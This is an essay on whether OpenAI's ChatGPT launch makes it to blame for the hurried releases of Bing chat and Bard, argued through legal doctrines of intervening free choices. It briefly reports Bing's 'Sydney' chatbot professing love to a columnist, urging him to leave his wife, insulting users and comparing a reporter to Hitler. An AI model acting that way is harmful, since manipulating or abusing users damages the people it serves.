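# OpenAI's blame for the rush to release Bing chat and Bard, and the free choices of Microsoft and Google

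## The chatbot launches of November 2022 to March 2023

Between November 2022 and March 2023, three American technology companies released chatbots to the public. OpenAI, a San Francisco company that began as a research laboratory, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, opened a preview of a chat feature for its search engine Bing on 7 February 2023. Google announced Bard on 6 February and opened it to the public in March. All three run on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Microsoft and Google had both built chatbots before ChatGPT but had not released them generally, and each announced one within ten weeks of ChatGPT's release.

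OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT clearly contributed to the rush to release Bing chat and Bard. How much blame OpenAI bears is less clear, because Microsoft and Google each decided what to release and when. A defender of OpenAI would naturally cite the legal idea that if one party acts and another then freely makes a choice that leads to harm, the second party's choice can relieve the first of responsibility.

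### The events in order

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free "research preview". In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) acknowledged that the system sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers and would sometimes follow harmful instructions, and that its filter would miss some unsafe content. The company wanted users to report problems, and it described the release as a step in "iterative deployment", its practice of releasing successive systems and applying what it learned from each to the next. OpenAI's president tweeted that a million people had used the chatbot within five days.

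In December, Google's management declared a "code red" over the threat to its search business, according to Grant and Metz, two New York Times reporters who had obtained an internal memo and an audio recording. They wrote that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, had upended the work of many groups, and that Google had moved staff from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to help develop and release new AI products in time for a conference in May. Google already had LaMDA, a chatbot that could rival ChatGPT, but it had reasons to hold it back. Advertising brought in more than 80 per cent of its revenue, and people have less reason to click on an advertisement when a chatbot answers their question outright. Chatbots also mix fiction with fact and can produce hateful text, which could damage Google's brand.

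On 23 January 2023 Microsoft announced a further investment in OpenAI, following those of 2019 and 2021. It described the sum as "multibillion dollar" but did not disclose the amount (DW, *Microsoft makes major investment in ChatGPT-creator OpenAI*, 2023). Microsoft (2023) called the deal the third phase of a long-term partnership and said each company could commercialise the resulting technology independently.

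Pichai had meanwhile promised investors that Google would release its latest AI "very soon". A week later, on 6 February, he introduced Bard in Google's *An important next step on our AI journey*, as Bove (2023) reported in *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*. Bard was available at once to "trusted testers", and Pichai said the wider public would get it in the coming weeks, after Google had combined the testers' feedback with its own internal testing. Microsoft held its event the next day. Microsoft (2023) wrote in its launch post that the new Bing ran on an OpenAI model more powerful than ChatGPT, with safeguards that the two companies had worked on together. A limited group could use it immediately, and Microsoft meant to extend the preview to millions within weeks. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the audience that the "race starts today" in search, as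 Goldman (2023) reported in *The ‘Race Starts Today’ in Search as Microsoft Reveals New OpenAI-Powered Bing*.

In a promotional clip released before Bard was open to the public, someone asked which discoveries of the James Webb Space Telescope would interest a nine-year-old. Bard answered, among other things, that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. A ground-based telescope in Chile had done that in 2004, as Fortune (2023) pointed out. On 8 February shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by as much as 9 per cent, and the company lost $100 billion in market value. Coulter and Bensinger (2023), in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, attributed the fall to the error, a company event that failed to impress, and investors' growing worry that Google was losing ground to Microsoft.

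Bing's problems emerged in conversations with its testers. On the evening of 14 February Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, spent two hours with the chatbot. It gave its name as Sydney, professed love for him and urged him to leave his wife. He published his account two days later, in *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023). According to NPR's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’*, the chatbot insulted another reporter and eventually compared the reporter to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. In *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft said that conversations of fifteen or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model tended to adopt the user's tone. On 17 February the company limited users to five exchanges per conversation and fifty per day. It said that only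 about 1 per cent of conversations had fifty or more messages.

Google opened Bard to people in the United States and Britain who signed up, again with a cap on the length of conversations. In *Try Bard and share your feedback*, Google admitted that Bard could confidently present false information, and gave an example in which it got a houseplant's scientific name wrong. Prakash (2023), in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes*, reported on 22 March that Pichai had warned that "things will go wrong". About a week later, Pichai compared Bard to a "souped-up Civic" in a race against more powerful cars.

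### Three harms under one word

"The rush" here means the release of Bing chat and Bard sooner, and with less internal review, than Microsoft's and Google's earlier practice would have allowed. Complaints about it might concern faulty products, weaker checking inside the firms, or a faster race across the industry. The evidence for these three complaints varies in quality.

Product faults are the most visible harm, but they are less clearly due to haste than they seem. Language models make things up, and Bard might well have done so even if Google had released it six months later. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, went further and told Roose that problems like Bing's would be "impossible to discover in the lab" (Mollman, 2023, *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing*). *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023), published six days later, casts doubt on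 that defence. It describes a post on Microsoft's own support forum, dated 23 November 2022, in which a user in India complained of abuse from a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney. Microsoft confirmed that it had been testing a chat feature under that code name in India since late 2020, using earlier models, though Fortune could not confirm that the user's quotations were genuine.

If they were, Microsoft could have learned of the behaviour without a preview in 169 countries, which counts against Scott's claim. But the complaint also came a week before ChatGPT launched, so a Microsoft chatbot was already abusing its users before Microsoft had an OpenAI launch to respond to. The rush may therefore not have caused some of Bing's problems.

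Weaker review is a different kind of harm, because it removes a safeguard whether or not a product then misbehaves. The evidence that Google weakened its review is fairly direct. It moved Trust and Safety staff onto product work and, according to The New York Times' *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on the A.I. Moment* (2023), set up a fast-track process for reviewing AI projects. Microsoft described its safeguards in general terms at the launch and did not say how long they had been tested, so a reduction in its review is harder to establish from its statements.

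The faster competition extended beyond Bing chat and Bard. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, reported that Google's code red required generative AI in every Google service with more than a billion users within months, and that Google planned over twenty AI products for the year. *Search War!* described how Baidu, China's search company, showed off its own language technology at about the same time. Sridhar Ramaswamy, a former head of advertising at Google who was running a small rival search engine, told Grant and Metz that he had been despondent the year before but now saw an opening for competition. But Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of the industry, accused Microsoft of having forced Google to abandon its caution to stay competitive.

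Marcus blamed Microsoft, not OpenAI, for the pressure on Google. The dates only partly support him. Google declared its code red in December and announced Bard a day before Microsoft's event, so ChatGPT more likely prompted both, though Bing may have had more influence on the decision to open Bard to the public in March. The defence that OpenAI's rivals made their own choices applies better to harms to users of Bing and Bard, since Microsoft and Google decided what those users would encounter, than to harms from the industry's race, in which OpenAI also took part.

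### Cause, responsibility and blame

An event is a but-for cause of an outcome if, without that event and with everything else unchanged, the outcome would not have happened as it did. This test counts far too many events as causes. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design that underlies modern large language models. Without it, there would have been no ChatGPT in 2022 and so no rush of this kind. The transformer paper is therefore a but-for cause of the rush, yet it would be odd to say that the researchers who wrote it brought the rush about.

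Causal responsibility is the narrower judgement that an outcome counts as somebody's doing. Only a few of an outcome's many but-for causes qualify, and much of the argument over OpenAI is about how to choose them. Blame also requires fault. A driver who keeps to a sensible speed and hits a dog that bolts from a hedge has killed the dog, but he is not to blame unless he was doing something wrong, such as reading his phone. OpenAI is therefore to blame for the rush only if its launch was a cause of the rush, the rush counts as partly OpenAI's doing, and OpenAI was at fault in launching as it did.

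All of this assumes that a company can act and be at fault. "Google decided" seems to mean more than "Pichai decided", even though a company has no mind apart from the people in it. Pichai says that somebody else in management declared the code red. Whoever it was, Google decided to hurry, because staff changed jobs, a new review process took effect and a product was released, all through channels that give certain people authority to commit the whole organisation. Firms also weigh reasons, as Google did with its advertising revenue and reputation, and they change course under criticism, as Microsoft did when it capped Bing's conversations. That is enough to treat a firm as an agent that decides, as the law already does when it lets people sue companies for what they have done.

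A firm is hardest to compare with a person when the question is what it knew. Ben Schmidt, who spotted the Indian user's complaint, remarked that the Microsoft representative who handled it had no idea what was going on. It is unclear whether Microsoft knew in November that its chatbot could become hostile to users. One employee saw the complaint, but the people who approved the February launch may never have seen it. A firm's choice is informed, roughly, if those with authority to decide knew the relevant facts, or if a properly working firm would have told them. OpenAI raises the same difficulty. In an account that Willison (2023) quotes, many employees with no direct part in the ChatGPT launch, some of them in safety roles, did not realise that it had happened.

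### The argument for excusing OpenAI

With those terms in hand, the defence of OpenAI goes like this:

1. ChatGPT's launch was a but-for cause of the rush.
2. Microsoft and Google chose to hurry freely, deliberately and with knowledge of what they were doing.
3. A later choice of that kind relieves the initiator, the party whose act came first, of responsibility for what follows from the choice.
4. So OpenAI is not to blame for the rush.

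The wording of (2) follows a test proposed by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, and (3) states the doctrine of *novus actus interveniens*, Latin for a new intervening act. The step from (3) to (4) also assumes that nobody is to blame for an outcome for which they are not causally responsible. A defender might say that there is no trick in the argument, and most people would agree. The argument protects OpenAI only from blame for what its rivals went on to do, so OpenAI could still be blamed for the launch itself if ChatGPT was a careless product.

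The defense of OpenAI does not need (1), since OpenAI would be even less to blame if it were false. Step (1) is a concession to the critic that the launch made a difference. The claim that OpenAI is not to blame for that difference depends on (2) and (3). Step (2) has to hold for each firm separately, and Microsoft's case raises a doubt that Google's does not, because a partner acting on a plan it shares with OpenAI hardly counts as a later decision-maker.

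Whether the free choices of Microsoft and Google remove OpenAI's blame matters only if the launch of ChatGPT was open to criticism in the first place. A critic can point out that OpenAI released a system it knew would state falsehoods fluently, and that within weeks its chief executive, Sam Altman, was calling ChatGPT "incredibly limited" and warning people not to rely on it for anything important. OpenAI can answer that it disclosed these limits on launch day, and that it had substantially reduced harmful and untruthful outputs by training the model on human judgements of its answers. These arguments concern ChatGPT's own faults. To blame OpenAI for the rush, a critic must also show that the company should have considered how its competitors would respond.

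People who defend OpenAI often say instead that someone else would have launched a chatbot soon anyway. This defence challenges (1), so it could succeed even if Google and Microsoft had had no real choice. The best evidence for it comes from Pichai. In a 2025 interview quoted in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025), he said that in a different world Google would "probably" have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". He was speaking nearly three years after the event and had an interest in showing that Google had not been far behind. But taken at face value, his remark helps the critic more than OpenAI, because he added that the chatbot still had many issues and had not reached a level where people would have accepted it from Google. On this account, Google would have launched a chatbot anyway, but ChatGPT changed when it launched and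 what state it was in, which is what "rush" refers to.

It is much less clear for Bing chat than for Bard whether the release depended on ChatGPT's public launch, and by how many months the launch sped it up. Microsoft's engineers had been testing a chat feature for two years, and Bing chat ran on a newer OpenAI model than ChatGPT did. Had OpenAI kept ChatGPT private, Microsoft could still have had the model and the partnership. But it would not have seen a million people try a chatbot in five days, which may have mattered a good deal to a company whose search engine few people used. Bass (2023) reported that Microsoft hoped to gain ground on Google by being first to offer conversational answers in search, a motive that did not depend on ChatGPT. OpenAI's decision to supply the model, however, was certainly necessary for Bing chat as it appeared in February.

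## The legal rule that a later free choice breaks the chain of responsibility

Step (3) of the defence of OpenAI, that a later free choice relieves the initiator of responsibility, comes from a rule that judges in England, America and other common-law countries apply mostly to deaths and injuries. Lawyers say that such a choice "breaks the chain of causation" between the first act and the harm. The phrase is figurative, because the first act remains a but-for cause. A court that finds a break decides only that the harm does not count as the first person's doing.

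### Hart and Honoré's test

Hart and Honoré gave the rule its best-known form in *Causation in the Law* (1959, revised 1985). They thought that judges who pick out a few causes from an event's many but-for causes mostly rely on everyday distinctions. *Causation Outside the Law* (Lipton 1992) summarizes their view. A house fire needs oxygen as well as an arsonist, but people name the arsonist as the cause, because they look for a voluntary human act or something out of the ordinary. Even a voluntary act no longer counts as the cause if a later one of the right kind comes between it and the harm. In Hart and Honoré's example, A throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken, which catches fire. Just as the flames are about to go out, B, who is not acting with A, deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré concluded that B caused the forest fire and A did not,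 even if A had wanted the forest to burn.

B's act has this effect because it is free, deliberate and informed, which means roughly that nobody forced B to act, he meant to do it, and he knew the relevant facts. The full test also requires that the later actor intend to exploit the situation the first one created, and that the two not be acting in concert. Hart and Honoré wrote that such an act "normally" relieves the first actor of responsibility, and they allowed exceptions. If someone leaves a car unlocked overnight in New York and a thief takes it, the owner's carelessness is still a cause of the loss, because thieves commonly exploit such opportunities. This exception could count against OpenAI, since companies commonly try to match a competitor's successful product.

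Hart and Honoré also distinguished three ways in which a person's act can be linked to a harm. A person can cause the harm directly, as when someone drops a match and starts a fire. A person can also give somebody else a reason to act, such as advice, a bribe or a threat, or give them the opportunity or means, such as an open door or a loaned gun. In the last two cases, another person's decision comes between the act and the harm. OpenAI's launch gave both Google and Microsoft a reason to hurry, and OpenAI also gave Microsoft the means by supplying a model, but it did not directly cause either release.

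People can still be liable for harm that they made possible. In a 1948 English case, a painter left a customer's front door unlocked while he went out for two hours, and a thief took some of the customer's possessions. The court made the painter pay for them. Hart and Honoré regarded this sort of liability as only "quasi-causal". Du Bois-Pedain (2021), in *Novus Actus and Beyond*, reports their view of an American case in which a woman swallowed poison immediately after a brutal rape and died. The court held her attacker responsible for the death. Hart and Honoré disagreed, because he had given her a reason to kill herself but had not compelled her to. By that reasoning, a competitor's popular product could hardly count as a cause of a company's decision to release its own.

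Lipton, a philosopher of science, doubted that our ordinary judgements about causes are so strict. In an example from Hart and Honoré, someone carelessly leaves a lift shaft open, and a boy who knows the lift isn't there poses as its operator and invites a passenger to step in. Lipton agreed that we would blame the boy, and perhaps only the boy, but he thought we might still call the open shaft a cause of the passenger's injuries. If he is right, the everyday notion of a cause does not by itself settle who is responsible, and the rule needs some other justification.

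### The autonomy doctrine

The lawyer Glanville Williams stated a version of this rule in a 1989 article, "Finis for Novus Actus?". He wrote that only "the final wielder of human autonomy in the matter", along with any accomplices, is responsible for the result. Under this autonomy doctrine, a later actor replaces the first as the person responsible if he is old enough, is of sound mind, knows fully what he is doing, and is not under intimidation or other pressure that the first actor's conduct produced. Williams meant the doctrine to settle who is responsible for the outcome, not to deny that human choices have causes. He accepted that one can study behaviour as the effect of outside influences, and that judges may consider those influences in sentencing.

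Du Bois-Pedain traces the reasoning to a view about action that some philosophers have held. On this view, only one will can control an act, so whatever B does voluntarily is wholly B's doing and cannot also be A's. The defence of OpenAI relies on the same assumption to get from "Google chose to hurry" to "the hurry was not OpenAI's doing".

It is hard to see why a free choice could not also be caused by someone else. If a landlord triples the rent and the tenant decides to leave after weeks of thought, the decision is the tenant's own, but the landlord has still driven him out. Michael Moore, an American legal philosopher, has similarly objected that people choose for reasons, and that choices have causes like everything else. Du Bois-Pedain quotes an early reviewer of Hart and Honoré who traced their view to a nineteenth-century reading of Kant on free will and said that German courts had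 hardly ever applied it.

Williams needed the exception for accomplices because his doctrine would otherwise let off too many people. On his view, someone who supplies a burglar with a crowbar has not caused the burglary, so the law has separate rules that make him liable for assisting it. The distinction between causing and assisting applies differently to Microsoft and Google, because OpenAI helped Microsoft build Bing chat but did nothing to help Google with Bard.

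### R v Kennedy (No 2)

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, adopted the doctrine in 2007 when it quashed Simon Kennedy's conviction for manslaughter. Kennedy lived in a hostel with a man named Bosque, who asked him for heroin. Kennedy prepared a syringe, for which Bosque paid him, and went back to his own room. Bosque injected himself, stopped breathing and died. The Court of Appeal had upheld the conviction in 2005, after the Criminal Cases Review Commission referred it for a fresh appeal in 2004.

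The Court of Appeal had asked the Lords when a person who supplies a drug is guilty of manslaughter if the user freely takes it and dies. The Lords answered, according to a later judgment published by The National Archives, "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult never." Lord Bingham explained that the criminal law treats informed adults of sound mind as able to decide for themselves. He listed exceptions for the young and the vulnerable, and for people acting under duress, necessity, deception or mistake.

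Du Bois-Pedain finds it odd that the Lords chose a heroin addict as their model of a free agent, since philosophers often use the addict as their standard example of someone who is not free. If an addict's choice counts as free under this test, Google's surely does too, since Google had weeks to deliberate and a large staff to advise it.

Bosque, though, risked his own life, while Google and Microsoft took risks with the people who used their chatbots. Part of the reason for sparing Kennedy is that adults may risk their own lives. The rule also covers later actors who harm others, as the petrol example shows, but that reason doesn't apply to them.

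### Moore's seven conditions

Moore wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, which gives a more detailed version of the rule. He collects the conditions under which courts have treated a later human act as "superseding" an earlier one:

1. The later actor acts after the initiator, because two people who act together are joint causes and neither supersedes the other.
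2. The later act contributes significantly to the harm.
3. The later actor has a motive that the initiator did not supply.
4. The later actor is seriously culpable for the harm, usually because he intended it and sometimes because he was reckless, whereas mere negligence is not enough.
5. The later actor's movements are under the control of his will, which excludes reflexes and anything done while asleep, unconscious or under hypnosis.
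6. Nobody and nothing has coerced the later actor, whether by threats, natural necessity or a legal duty.
7. The later actor is a responsible agent, and so is not very young, insane or very drunk.

Several of these conditions are easy to apply to the chatbots. Google and Microsoft acted after OpenAI, their decisions greatly affected what the public received, and a firm that decides through its proper officers is the closest corporate equivalent of a sober adult. Whether competition coerced Google depends on what Google stood to lose by waiting. The conditions about motive and culpability are harder to apply.

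Google's management declared the code red because of ChatGPT, so its motive came partly from OpenAI. On a broad reading of the condition, OpenAI therefore supplied the motive, and Google's choice did not break the chain. But on that reading no later act would ever break the chain, because anyone who exploits a situation is responding to it, including the man with the petrol. On a narrow reading, an initiator supplies a motive only by asking, paying or inciting someone to act. OpenAI did none of those things to Google, which had wanted to protect its search business long before ChatGPT.

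In *Latif* (1996), a supplier abroad handed heroin meant for Britain to an undercover agent, and a customs officer then carried it into the country on his superior's orders. The Lords held that the supplier had not imported the drugs, because the officer had not been acting on the supplier's instructions. The supplier's conduct had obviously prompted the operation, so the Lords cannot have been using the broad reading. The decision fits Google's case, because Google did not act on OpenAI's behalf. But the officer's purpose was opposed to the supplier's, and the supplier posed no threat to him. Google was responding to a danger that OpenAI had created, and it is not obvious that Google's motive was still its own when OpenAI had made it urgent.

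The culpability condition is a larger obstacle for the defence. Neither company intended its chatbot to mislead or insult anybody. To be reckless, a person must knowingly take an unjustified risk. Google knew and said that Bard could confidently present false information, but it also limited access and warned users, so the risk may have been reasonable. If Google was merely careless, Moore's condition is not met, and its choice does not reduce OpenAI's responsibility for the resulting errors. The defence is stronger for the weaker review, because Google deliberately put AI projects on a faster track, knowing that this sped up its own checks, though one could argue about how serious a wrong that was.

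The defence therefore depends on a harsh view of OpenAI's rivals. Someone who thinks Google's early release was sensible, or only slightly careless, can't use Google's choice to break the chain. They may also think the rush did little harm, in which case OpenAI has little to answer for anyway. But anyone who thinks the harm was serious and Google was only negligent can't use Moore's version of the rule to defend OpenAI.

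Courts have not followed the list exactly. The customs officer in *Latif* did nothing wrong, and Bosque was hardly culpable for his own death, yet both acts broke the chain. Moore is summarising patterns in many decisions, so a defender of OpenAI could reply that serious fault is usual in these cases but not necessary.

### Later acts that did not break the chain

In *R v Pagett* (1983), a man used another person as a shield, and a police officer who shot at him killed the hostage. The officer acted voluntarily and, du Bois-Pedain points out, culpably enough to support a civil claim for negligence. The court nevertheless held that Pagett had caused the death. Williams defended the result by saying that the police were under pressure from Pagett and so were not acting freely. Du Bois-Pedain replies that a later actor is always responding in some degree to what the first one did, and that the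 question is when this response breaks the chain. She doubts that anyone can honestly describe the officer's shot as unfree, unintended or uninformed.

Moore's list makes the result easier to explain. The officer acted out of necessity and duty, and at worst he was negligent. Pagett also gave him his motive, even though the officer already wanted to survive before the siege. A pre-existing wish therefore cannot be enough to make a response independent, and Google's wish to keep its revenue likewise existed before ChatGPT. However, a gunman puts people under a very different sort of pressure from a company that releases a popular chatbot.

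Courts reach similar results when a doctor treats a wounded person badly. In *Smith* (1959), a man stabbed another with a bayonet. The victim's bearers dropped him twice on the way to the medical station, where the medical officer misjudged the injury and gave the wrong treatment. The court upheld Smith's murder conviction because the wound was still an "operating" cause of death. In *Jordan* (1956), the stab wound had largely healed when hospital staff gave the patient too much intravenous fluid and a drug they knew he could not tolerate. He died of the treatment, and the court held that the attacker had not caused the death. The doctors' freedom does not explain the different rulings, since they acted voluntarily in both cases. The rulings differed because only Smith's victim was still bleeding from the original wound.

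Simester (2017), in *Causation in (Criminal) Law*, builds much of his theory on this contrast. He argues that if an unbroken physical process leads from someone's act to the harm, that act remains a cause whatever anyone else does, and other people can only be causes alongside it. No such process leads from ChatGPT to Bard's mistake about the telescope. But an OpenAI model generated the replies that disturbed Bing's testers. OpenAI's contribution to that harm looks more like Smith's wound than Jordan's, because its model was still operating when the harm occurred.

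The hardest of the cases is *R v Wallace* (2018). Wallace poured acid over a former lover as he slept, so that nobody else would want him. The victim spent six months in an induced coma and woke to constant pain and permanent disfigurement. He hoped for some improvement until doctors ruled it out, then moved to Belgium, his home country, and asked for euthanasia. Doctors established that he was of sound mind and that his request was voluntary and lasting, and gave him a lethal injection. Prosecutors charged Wallace with murder.

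The trial judge stopped the murder charge, accepting that the choices made in Belgium had broken the chain. The Court of Appeal disagreed and told him to let the jury decide whether, at the time of the attack, it was reasonably foreseeable that the victim would take his own life because of his injuries. The jury did not convict Wallace of murder but found her guilty of causing grievous bodily harm with intent, and the judge gave her a life sentence with a minimum of twelve years. *Wallace* is therefore authority that a carefully considered choice does not automatically relieve the initiator of responsibility, although the initiator in that case was not found guilty of the death that followed.

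### Du Bois-Pedain's objections

Under Hart and Honoré's formula, Wallace should have had an excellent defence, because the Belgian procedure exists to make sure that a patient's decision is free, deliberate and informed. Du Bois-Pedain thinks it would be absurd if these safeguards worked in the attacker's favour. She compares the case to that of a woman who becomes pregnant through rape and decides to have an abortion. The woman's doctors may be free to refuse to perform it, but nobody would conclude that the rapist is not responsible for her needing one.

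The formula also gives odd results when victims react to an attack. In *Roberts* (1971), a young woman jumped out of a moving car to escape a man who was grabbing at her clothes. The court held him responsible for her injuries and said that only a reaction too "daft" for any reasonable person to foresee would have broken the chain. In *Blaue* (1975), a man stabbed a Jehovah's Witness, who refused the blood transfusion that would have saved her. The court held him responsible for her death. If freedom and deliberation were what mattered, her considered refusal should have broken the chain more easily than even a daft leap made in panic.

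It can also be hard to decide whether a choice was informed. In *Field* (2021), a man who stood to inherit from his victim secretly drugged him for months to make him think he was losing his mind, and later encouraged him to drink whisky, intending it to kill him. The victim knew that he was drinking whisky. To uphold the conviction, the Court of Appeal had to accept that his choice was uninformed because he did not know that the man wanted him to die. Du Bois-Pedain agrees that the killer's intention matters but denies that it made the victim's choice less informed. In her view, it matters because someone who is trying to cause a death already has every reason not to act as he does, and can't complain if his plan succeeds through someone else's choice.

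She recommends replacing the formula with an overall judgement that takes account of how strong a stimulus the first person gave, how much of the response came from the later actor's own character, and whether the first person intended the result. She builds on the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that expectable responses are less likely to break the chain. All of these are matters of degree, and she calls trying to turn them into strict rules "a fool's errand". Her approach makes verdicts harder to predict, which is a serious drawback in criminal law, but it fits *Pagett* and *Wallace* without pretending that the police or the patient lacked a will of their own. On her approach, OpenAI is somewhat less to blame because it did not aim at the rush, as its stated purpose was to learn from users, but Google's freedom alone does not clear OpenAI.

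### Simester's defence of the rule

Simester keeps the rule but gives it a different foundation. He agrees with Moore that free choices have causes, but argues that a mature person's decision has so many sources that one outside influence usually gets lost among them. Similarly, someone who drops a ping-pong ball into a turbulent stream does not control which channel it ends up in. There are exceptions, such as a threat frightening enough to dominate someone's reasoning, which can cause even a rational choice.

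He also accepts that free choices are sometimes predictable. He imagines a man who beats a gang member unconscious and leaves him in a dangerous part of town, foreseeing that a rival gang may find him. A rival then deliberately shoots him dead. In criminal law the first attacker has not killed the victim, but in tort, the law of compensation for wrongs, he would typically have to pay for the death. Since the facts are the same, the difference must come from the purposes of the two branches of law.

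Simester justifies the criminal rule by a principle of personal control, that nobody should have the power to deliberately make another person guilty of a crime. In *Porter v Honey* (1988), an estate agent had lawfully put up a "For Sale" board when a competitor added a second one, which made it an offence to display either. The House of Lords quashed the first agent's conviction because he had no control over the second board. Simester argues that a conviction is personal and changes someone's standing in the community, so it should depend on what that person does himself. He concedes that the principle has less force in tort.

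Stark (2025), in *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation*, is not persuaded by the structure of Simester's theory. On the usual view, which Stark is inclined to keep, a court begins with all the but-for causes and uses the rule about later acts to exclude some of them. Simester begins with physical processes and asks when responsibility may extend across the gap between them. The order affects who has to make the argument. On the usual view, OpenAI's launch counts until something excludes it, so OpenAI's defender must show that Google's decision excludes it. On Simester's view, the launch doesn't count at first, so the critic must explain why responsibility should extend to Google's product at all.

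### From legal liability to moral blame

If Simester is right, the rule serves to protect people from criminal conviction and does not reflect a deep fact about causes that moral judgement must respect. Nobody proposes to convict OpenAI of anything. The complaint is that it carelessly set off something harmful, so the closest legal comparison is a tort claim, where a later free choice protects the earlier party much less. Tort law also has its own purposes, though, and someone can blame OpenAI without thinking it should pay damages.

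The law also separates causing harm from being responsible for it. An earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that people are often legally responsible for harm that others caused, and that a person who causes harm is not always responsible for it. Hart and Honoré drew a similar distinction. In a passage in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Hart and Honoré, selections from Causation in the Law*, they treat a connection with harm that would justify moral censure as only one of the things that bear on legal liability. A court may therefore have good reasons to let someone off despite such a connection. Hart and Honoré believed that the rule reflects ordinary thinking, a claim that psychologists have since tested by experiment. But a defender who relies on ordinary thinking does not need the authority of the courts.

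Some of the reasons behind the rule also apply to blame. It would be unfair if a bad decision by Google made OpenAI's conduct worse, and a critic can avoid this by judging OpenAI on the risk it took in November 2022. But moral judgement does not need the sharp cut-off that a criminal verdict requires. A jury has to find Kennedy guilty of manslaughter or not guilty, while a critic can hold Google responsible for Bard and also assign OpenAI some lesser blame for the pressure on Google.

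In *Hughes* (2013), an unlicensed and uninsured man was driving carefully when a driver high on heroin swerved into his path and died in the collision. The Supreme Court held that the unlicensed man had not caused the death, because there was nothing wrong with his driving. Simester thinks this was a mistake about causation, since the car plainly contributed to the crash. Du Bois-Pedain takes the case to mean that people answer for a harm only when it results from the kind of risk that made their conduct wrong. Her principle seems right as a condition on blame, and it explains why ChatGPT's falsehoods are not enough to make OpenAI answerable for the rush. Google hurried because ChatGPT was popular, and a more accurate ChatGPT would have given it at least as much reason to hurry.

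## Whether Google chose freely under competitive pressure

According to step (2) of the defence, Google hurried freely, deliberately and knowing what it was doing. The obvious objection is that ChatGPT left Google no real alternative. Some people at the company saw it that way at the time, and one executive described the AI effort to Grant and Metz as make or break for Google's future. If that was literally true, Google was in a position like that of the police officer in *Pagett*, who shot back at a gunman and killed the hostage, and its choice does not protect OpenAI from blame.

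Courts accept only a few kinds of pressure as making a choice unfree. Moore's conditions include threats, natural necessity and legal duty. According to LawTeacher's *R v Pagett*, the judges held that neither a reasonable act of self-preservation nor an act done under a legal duty can break the chain of causation. Because self-preservation must be reasonable, pressure alone would not make Google's choice unfree, and its response must also have been a sensible way of protecting itself.

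In *Pagett, Regina v* (1983), Lord Justice Robert Goff and two colleagues also gave a version of the test that does not mention freedom. They wrote that the later act must be "so independent of the act of the accused" that the law should regard it as the cause. A choice can be free without being independent in this sense. Google was plainly responding to ChatGPT, so a critic who adopts Goff's wording does not have to show that OpenAI forced Google to do anything. The defence of OpenAI, however, fails if Google had no free choice.

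### The squib in the market

*Scott v Shepherd* (1773) is the best precedent for a firm that says it had to respond. Shepherd threw a lit squib, a small firework, into a crowded covered market in Somerset, where it landed on a gingerbread seller's stall. A bystander named Willis threw it across the market to protect himself and the stallholder, and it landed among the goods of another trader, Ryal. Ryal threw it on and hit Scott in the face just as it exploded. Scott lost an eye and sued Shepherd.

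Most of the judges found Shepherd liable. Chief Justice De Grey said he did not consider Willis and Ryal free agents, because they were "acting under a compulsive necessity for their own safety and self-preservation". Casebriefs' *Scott v. Shepherd* explains that Ryal threw the squib to save his goods, which makes him the more useful comparison for Google. If a trader who protects his stock acts under compulsion, perhaps a company that protects its revenue does too.

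But Ryal had a few seconds to act, while Google opened Bard to the public almost sixteen weeks after ChatGPT came out. The squib was also going to explode whatever Ryal did, and he could only affect where. Justice Nares, who sided with De Grey, said that neither man had given the squib any new power to do harm. Google did add a new harm, because Bard's false answers came from Google's own model, and the public would not have received them if Google had kept the model in-house.

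The comparison works better for the race across the industry. Google responded to pressure in a way that put pressure on other companies, much as Willis protected himself by putting Ryal in danger. A critic can say that OpenAI started the race and that everyone afterwards passed the danger on.

Justice Blackstone, who dissented, thought Willis and Ryal were free agents who had acted carelessly on their own judgement. They could have brushed the squib to the ground or thrown it out of the open sides of the building. In his view, only "inevitable necessity" justified injuring a third person, not fear for one's goods or even one's safety. This is a good argument against Google, because even if it had to respond to ChatGPT somehow, it did not have to cut short its own checks.

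Blackstone's dissent does less for OpenAI, though. He objected to the kind of lawsuit Scott had brought, and thought Shepherd would probably be liable in a different kind. He therefore believed both that the bystanders were free and that the first thrower might have to pay. But he worried about how far such liability would extend. If someone tosses a football into the street and a hundred people kick it before it breaks a window, he said, the owner should surely sue only the person who kicked it through the glass. OpenAI can rely on this example more if Google was joining in, like the people kicking the football, than if it was protecting itself, as Ryal was.

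### How Google decided

Most of what is known about Google's decision comes from the New York Times and Bloomberg. In January 2023, the New York Times described a slide presentation about Google's plans, in an article that Khaleej Times reprinted. According to the slides, the Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of senior executives, met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release to review products that Google expected to show at its May conference. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had left their daily roles in 2019, but in December 2022 they held several meetings with executives and approved plans to add more chatbot features to search.

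By then Sundar Pichai had decided to get a set of AI products ready immediately. The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) reported that the company's whole agenda changed in nine days. On a Friday shortly before Christmas, Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told four of his staff to prepare new slides for a meeting on product safety, although they had spent weeks on the old ones. Walker had to persuade the review council to "throw off their customary caution and do as they were told". The reporters called Pichai's decision an "edict" and said that edicts were rare at Google.

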